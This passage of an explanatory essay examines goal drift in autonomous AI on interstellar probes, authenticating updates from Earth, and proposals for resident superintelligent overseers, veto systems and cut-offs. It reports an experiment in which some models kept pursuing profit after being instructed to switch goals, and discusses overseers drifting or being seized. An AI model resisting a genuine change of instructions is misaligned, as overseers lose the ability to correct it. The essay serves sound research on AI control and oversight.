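| Grows by 0.05 a year in one direction | After 59 years |
| Changes by 0.05 a year in a random direction | After about 3,400 years |
| Rises to 1 and stays there | Never |
| Has a 1% chance each year of jumping from 0 to 10 | After about 9 years, if nobody can tell whether it has jumped |

None of these rates was measured. The experiments were measured in steps, not years, and nobody knows how many steps of a trading game correspond to a year in space. But the table shows that a small risk of sudden collapse can matter more than decades of slow drift.

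Restoring the original system on arrival would reset the drift and give the principal another 59 years under the first pattern. But the probe would lose what it had learned on the way, unless it could transfer that knowledge to the restored system without the drift.

### A system that can't change and one that can

The most direct way to prevent drift is to make the aims impossible to alter, but this also preserves the makers' mistakes. Suppose a probe's mandate forbids it to land on worlds with signs of life and lists the gases that count as signs. If biologists discover organisms 20 years after launch that produce none of those gases, a probe that can't change the list might land on a world where such organisms live. Letting the probe change the list might prevent this, but the probe could then also remove gases until it was allowed to land anywhere.

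Finnveden and colleagues write that an institution could avoid drift by refusing to consider any argument that might change its values and by stopping all philosophical inquiry. In the extreme case, it could also stop technological progress so that no new situation would test its principles. Such an institution could be stable even if its values made no sense, and the researchers hope few people would want to build one. The approach would suit a probe especially badly, since its job is to find things nobody expected.

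A system that resists drift can also resist correction. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then instructed them to make cutting emissions their goal instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A principal would want a system that ignores pressure from its surroundings but accepts a genuine change of instructions, and passing a test for one of these qualities doesn't show that a system has the other.

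### Updates from Earth

A principal could try to escape the dilemma by letting people change the probe's aims but forbidding the probe to change them itself. Hein and Baxter expect the AI on an interstellar probe to handle upgrades during the flight. For upgrades from Earth, it would have to confirm who sent them and check whether they fit.

Authenticating commands from Earth becomes harder as a mission ages. A digital signature relies on a mathematical problem that forgers can't solve at launch but may be able to solve 60 years later. Engineers could instead load the probe with a long list of random keys before launch, keep a duplicate on Earth and use each key once. With a suitable method, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a forger who hadn't seen the list, but people would have to keep the duplicate secret for decades.

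The size of an update also limits what the principal can change. At Voyager 1's 160 bits per second, a 10,000-character revision of the mandate would take under ten minutes to transmit, while a replacement AI model with a trillion one-byte weights would take nearly 1,600 years. A more powerful transmitter on Earth would help, but over a similarly slow link the principal could only correct the original system, not replace it.

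An update must also work on a system that may have changed itself. If the probe revised its software once a month, it would make about 100 changes in the 8.6 years between sending Earth a description of its software and receiving an update based on that description. The update could include a digital fingerprint of the version it was written for, so the probe could reject it if its own software didn't match. However, a corrected update would then take at least another 8.6 years to arrive.

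Engineers could avoid some mismatches by keeping the mandate, and the program that installs updates, in memory that the probe can't rewrite. For everything else, the probe could test the update on a spare computer first and keep the old version, since a vote among the copies wouldn't catch a fault that the update had introduced into all of them. Even a perfectly installed update might not have the intended effect, because if the probe's concept of "life" has shifted, it will use the shifted concept to interpret a new rule about life.

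Finally, the aims of the people at home may change more than the probe's. Sixty years after launch, the agency that holds the keys might order a scientific probe to serve as a military outpost. Obeying would not be goal drift by the definition used here, because the proper authority would have approved the change. The founders might still consider it a worse betrayal than anything the probe could have done by itself.

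### Fidelity or revision

The strongest argument for keeping the original aims is that other people relied on them. A government might have approved the launch, and the public accepted it, only because they were promised that the probe would never land on a living world. That promise would have given them little assurance if a later agency could cancel it with one message. Fixed aims also give auditors a definite standard for judging the probe's conduct. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that humane values and institutions such as liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

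The case for revision is that founders can be badly wrong, including about morality. A machine that still pursued the Royal African Company's aims from 1680 would be trading in enslaved people today. People affected by a probe's actions decades after launch also have a claim to influence it, and they will know more than its founders did. For the same reasons, Finnveden and colleagues warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could threaten humanity's whole future.

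A system can be open to revision without being allowed to revise itself. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes or for caution. On one programming task, they also let the agents rewrite these statements as they worked. The performance gap between the best and worst statements shrank to about a third of its original size, because the best became less effective and the worst improved. Most of the statements also became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. The study measured programming scores, not whether the new values were morally better. Its results suggest that a system may turn general principles into advice about its current job, which would be a poor guide when the job changes.

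The case for fidelity is strongest for limits that protect others, while the case for revision is strongest for the mission's own goals. A principal could therefore let later authorities change the research programme freely and tighten any prohibition with a single authenticated message, but require two messages sent ten years apart to lift a prohibition. This rule would delay a landing by ten years if the founders' ban on landing turned out to be a mistake. But if a reckless government sent the first message to lift the ban, its successors could keep the ban in place by not sending the second.

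## Overseers that travel with the system

A rule that takes two messages to lift protects a living world only if the probe obeys it. If the probe disobeys, anyone sent from Earth to stop it would arrive decades too late. Some researchers therefore want to send a *resident overseer* with the probe to enforce the rules. This is a separate AI system that restrains everyone else at the destination, including other AI systems and any human settlers. The most detailed plan for one is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

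The plan is meant for probes that could found settlements, which might then launch their own probes. Governing these settlements from Earth would be harder than governing any past empire. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to Alpha Centauri takes 17 times as long.

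### Why more settlements could mean more danger

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling other stars would make humanity less safe from disasters that can spread across a galaxy. People often argue that settlement would make humanity safer because no asteroid or war on Earth could then kill everyone, but vacuum decay is an example of a disaster that could spread between stars. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might start a bubble of different physics that would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. One reckless settlement could destroy all the others without warning, because no signal can travel faster than the bubble.

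Stone's argument is that a tiny risk becomes large when enough independent settlements run it for long enough. If each of *N* settled star systems has a chance *p* per year of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵀ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺᵀ.

Suppose there are a million systems and *p* is one in a billion. A single system would then have a one in a million chance of starting a disaster in 1,000 years, but the chance that at least one of the million would do so is about 63%. A forum comment, *Probability of s-risk*, estimates that our galaxy has at least ten billion systems that people could settle. With that many, the chance would reach 63% in about five weeks.

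The calculation assumes that the settlements' risks are independent. In the sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone accepts that this may be wrong and calls it one of the strongest objections. Advanced civilisations might reach the same moral conclusions, or run on similar AI systems, so that nearly all of them would refuse to take the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that every settlement is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that each has ten times the original risk. The average risk per settlement is unchanged, but the chance of a disaster within 1,000 years falls from 63% to 10%.

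The risk at every settlement also depends on the same physics. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, the risk of it is zero everywhere. Damon Binder, whom Forethought also cites, estimates a chance of about 25% that someone could deliberately trigger it, even with the most advanced technology possible. If the one-in-a-billion figure applies only when triggering it is possible, the 63% falls to 16%.

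The yearly risk may also change over time. If it fell by 1% a year in every system, the chance of a disaster would be about 10% after 1,000 years and would hardly rise after that. Stone's claim that disaster becomes nearly certain therefore holds only if the yearly risk doesn't fall too fast. The risk could also rise as settlements multiply and gain access to more energy.

Finally, the argument applies only to disasters that spread and that nobody can stop. Stone's 2025 list included self-replicating machines built to destroy civilisations, and Stone guessed there was a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation. At the time, Stone thought attackers would eventually overcome any defence. By 2026, Stone leaned towards thinking that defenders have the advantage, and put the chance that any galaxy-ending danger is real at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

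These doubts weaken the title's claim that interstellar travel will "probably" doom the future, but even a 10% risk would justify a lot of precaution when everything is at stake. Other harms, such as a settlement creating suffering on an enormous scale, would ruin only the star system where they happen. These harms don't depend on unknown physics, and Forethought notes that the risk is fairly independent from one system to the next. With enough settlements, some would probably cause such harm.

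### From a watchman on Earth to one on every probe

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and broken contracts and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes giving a similar role to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. It would stop countries from invading one another or prematurely sending out probes to claim large parts of space. It would also prevent large biological attacks and block the construction of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. Neyman adds that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022.

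Neyman's watchman would work on Earth during a dangerous transition, and a consensus of the major powers could change its duties or retire it. A supplement on space to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, briefly mentions that probes sent to colonise other stars might also have to carry a nightwatchman, to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

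Forethought developed that remark into a plan in August 2026. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent overseer, except very slow probes and those that can't copy themselves, which Forethought says pose no threat. Hein and Baxter's Explorer would therefore probably not need an overseer, but a Founder would. The overseer has to be in place by the time the first dangerous probe leaves, because one sent later might never catch up, or might arrive after a settlement has become strong enough to defeat it.

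At the destination, the overseer would enforce a short code against violating property rights, risking the destruction of the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The settlers would otherwise govern themselves. To enforce the code, the overseer would need what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat everyone else in the system combined. It would watch for large industrial projects and inspect how people used computing power. If settlers built a new superintelligence, the overseer would make sure it either shared the overseer's aims or couldn't interfere.

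The overseer would also prevent probes from leaving without a copy of it, so the code would spread as fast as the settlements did. The overseer could stop settlers from burning huge amounts of energy to reach new stars before their rivals.

The overseer might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone and enforce contracts between distant settlements, though both duties are optional. Forethought imagines someone on Earth who makes a deal with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy and, about two million years later, learns that the partner has been cheating all along. If each party had an overseer nearby, neither would have to wait for news from the other before the contract was enforced.

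Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after a vote or when scientists discovered a new way to destroy the universe. But if Earth called a vote that included settlers at Alpha Centauri, the call, the ballots and the result would each take 4.3 years to travel, so a new rule couldn't take effect there for 12.9 years. For a settlement 100 light years away, it would take 300 years. During that time, overseers in different places would be enforcing different versions of the code. The most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving updates because the universe is expanding.

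### One flaw in every copy

If all the overseers were identical and shared a bug, every settlement would be subject to a faulty system that nobody could overpower. Forethought proposes building overseers in very different ways, though it admits that more designs mean a greater chance that at least one is flawed.

This trade-off is easy to underestimate. In the earlier illustration, suppose that overseers stop 99% of attempts to start a galaxy-wide disaster. Suppose also that each design independently has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that leads to such a disaster within 1,000 years.

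| Arrangement | Chance of a galaxy-wide disaster within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| No overseers | 63% |
| Overseers with no hidden flaws | 1% |
| One design everywhere | 6% |
| Ten designs | 41% |

Using ten designs removes more than half of the benefit, because a single bad one is enough to destroy everyone. Using several designs is much more attractive for harms that stay local, such as an overseer that becomes a tyrant in its own system. On average, 5% of settlements would still have a flawed overseer, but the chance that every settlement had one would fall from 5% to about one in ten trillion. The best number of designs therefore depends on which kind of failure is more likely, which nobody knows yet.

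### A bad code made permanent

A system powerful enough to enforce good rules everywhere could also enforce bad ones. Forethought concedes that adopting the code would be a "lock-in event", one that fixes part of the future permanently. The code could prevent moral progress if it were too broad and hard to change, but if it were too narrow or easy to change, people would find ways around it or rewrite it for their own purposes. Forethought replies that people should settle the final version only after careful reflection, and that the alternatives could fix even more of the future. For instance, a single wise AI could make every important decision in each system, which would leave people much less freedom.

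Even the short code includes contested choices, such as property rights. An overseer that enforced them would preserve whatever distribution of property existed when it was launched. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the AI Futures Project's scenario could turn the wealth people hold before superintelligence into permanent claims on whole galaxies. The scenario's supplement considers handing out resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium, which would give people a chance to correct a bad allocation before the next round.

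Some of the prohibitions are also hard to define. According to comments on *AI 2040*, its supplement acknowledges that advanced AI may have to help work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. If so, the makers could not finish writing the code until they had built something like the system meant to enforce it.

### Surveillance

An overseer would have to detect secret weapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it, so it might need to monitor every large factory in a star system. Forethought accepts that this could reduce the value of the future for people who care about privacy or self-determination, but argues that surveillance could match the danger. For example, the overseer could tolerate some tax evasion but would have to be extremely thorough about anything that might trigger vacuum decay.

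Forethought also suggests that the overseers could switch themselves off once people had settled every star they could reach and the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. After that, a disaster in one galaxy couldn't spread to the others. But that separation is roughly 100 billion years away. Expansion also doesn't pull apart the stars within a galaxy, so settlements in the Milky Way, such as one at Alpha Centauri, would remain a danger to each other. Forethought acknowledges that switching off the overseers would also end their protection against extreme suffering.

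The plan depends above all on AI systems that provably enforce a narrow code and do nothing else. Forethought says that nobody should trust any present government with this much power, since tools for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build such systems, but it "would probably oppose" its own proposal if they can't provide guarantees this strong. People who cite the plan as an argument for sending powerful AI to other stars should include that condition, because nobody can meet it today.

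### Does the overseer solve the delegation problem?

An overseer at Alpha Centauri would act without timely supervision, like the probe it restrains. Stone warns that an enforcer could be corrupted, drift from its original aims or start the disaster it was meant to prevent, and by design nobody nearby could stop it.

A simple comparison shows how trustworthy the overseer would have to be. Let *p* again be the yearly chance that a settlement without an overseer starts a disaster, let *e* be the share of disasters that the overseer would prevent, and let *q* be the yearly chance that it causes one itself. Sending it reduces the risk only if

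*q* < *ep*.

If *p* is one in a billion and *e* is 99%, *q* must be slightly less than one in a billion. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion years of failure-free operation, totalled across all the copies they ran. Forethought sets a similarly high standard, hoping for far less than one expected failure across all civilisations and the whole future. If settlements are much more dangerous than this, the standard is easier to meet. With a *p* of one in 1,000, even an overseer with a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster would be a great improvement.

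Forethought hopes to reach its standard with backups, error correction and formally verified software. As with a probe's mandate, these methods can't supply the specification itself. They can't define "astronomical suffering" or determine which physics experiments are dangerous. An overseer would have to make those judgements itself, and settlers who disagreed would have to wait years for a ruling from Earth.

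Still, moving the problem to an overseer may also make it smaller. A settlement's inhabitants could change in many ways over centuries, and nobody can test their descendants before launch. If an overseer didn't drift, it would have the same design in year 500 as at departure. Its makers could also spend decades examining it before launch. Its job would be easier than an explorer's in one respect, because it could usually forbid a doubtful project without finding a better one.

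The updates create a separate weakness, because anyone who took over the authority to change the code would control the strongest force in every settlement within reach of their signal. For example, a government that seized the transmitter on Earth could update every overseer to treat criticism of that government as a threat. Restricting updates to new prohibitions wouldn't prevent this, because a ban on criticism is a prohibition. The overseers would need some limits that no update could change, and any mistake in those limits would be permanent.

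### Weaker forms of local oversight

A principal that can't trust a superintelligent overseer could send a simpler one. The easiest to check is an independent cut-off, a small device with its own sensors and no ability to learn. On a probe that carries a factory, it could cut the power whenever the factory started to make a second engine. Engineers could verify it thoroughly, and it would have no aims that could drift. But it could block only what its makers had foreseen, and a capable AI might build an engine from parts the sensors didn't recognise. In a forum comment that Forethought quotes, Avi Parrack suggests combining many such narrow mechanisms with provably safe AI systems.

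Another possibility is a second AI system that can veto the first one's decisions but can't act by itself. Neyman describes several similar arrangements. In one, a system chooses an action, another checks that it falls within the mandate, and a third carries it out. In another, China and the United States each build a watchman, and each watchman oversees the other country. Neyman leaves open what happens when the two disagree. If the disagreement is over whether a probe should land, the probe can stay in orbit. Braking on arrival can't wait, so the mandate would have to exempt it from the veto.

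Requiring several systems to agree makes dangerous actions less likely, but it also makes necessary ones more likely to be blocked. Suppose each of three systems wrongly approves a dangerous landing 10% of the time and wrongly rejects a necessary repair 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve the landing only 0.1% of the time, but at least one rejects the repair about 6% of the time. Unanimity therefore suits landings better than repairs. As with votes among copies, any shared flaw would raise the chance of approving a dangerous landing above 0.1%.

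Some proposals would take enforcement away from the overseer. Stone quotes Jacob Watts, who imagines a monitoring system that deletes everything it sees unless it finds signs of a dangerous project, in which case it alerts others but does not intervene. This would be less intrusive and leave less power in one place. Whether an alert would help depends on how long the project takes. If settlers needed 20 years to build a dangerous machine, Earth could reply to the alert in time, but a mission to stop them would arrive too late. The alert would be far more useful to neighbours in the same star system, if they were strong enough to intervene.

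Stone also considers limiting how much energy and matter a group may own. If vacuum decay required the energy of 100 stars, groups that owned one star each couldn't trigger it alone. Neighbours could enforce the limit by joining forces against any group that exceeded it. However, several groups might pool their resources, and a limit would be useless against dangers that need little energy. Nobody knows how much energy vacuum decay would take, or whether it is possible at all.

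Sending probes that can't found an independent society would be safer still. They could collect data or raw materials. Without the means to copy themselves or build large industries, they would fall below Forethought's threshold for needing an overseer, so the principal would not have to send a more powerful AI system to control them. They would still need a strict mandate, because they could contaminate a living world.

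### Waiting until people know more

The remaining alternative is to postpone the dangerous missions. Stone wants a long period of reflection before anyone settles another star, since the first mission might start an expansion that nobody could call back. One reader replied that humanity would almost certainly build superintelligence, and put it in charge of managing physical dangers, long before an interstellar civilisation existed. Stone answered that the first launch is the decisive moment, and that it might come earlier. Forethought also thinks waiting may be wise, to choose the code and to learn which dangers are physically possible.

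People could learn from experience as well as reflection during the delay. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the nightwatchman proposal suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and studying what goes wrong after each step. This seems one of the most useful suggestions in the debate. People could also test an overseer on a real settlement in the outer solar system, although, like a probe tested near Neptune, it would know that help was close.

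Delaying a launch may not delay arrival by as much, because later probes could be faster. A probe that averaged half the speed of light would reach Alpha Centauri in 8.6 years instead of 40, so it could leave 31 years later and still arrive at the same time. Stone points out that a faster ship could also catch up with early settlers and bring them an overseer, but they might refuse it.

Postponing launches has its own enforcement problem, since a single government or company could defeat the purpose by launching early. It would also be harder to justify if other civilisations exist, because Stone thinks a humanity that stayed small might then have no influence over how they behaved. But a ban on launches would at least be enforced on Earth, where communication delays are short. Inspectors can visit a launch site, and if they wrongly stop a harmless probe, its owners can appeal and launch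 it the following year.
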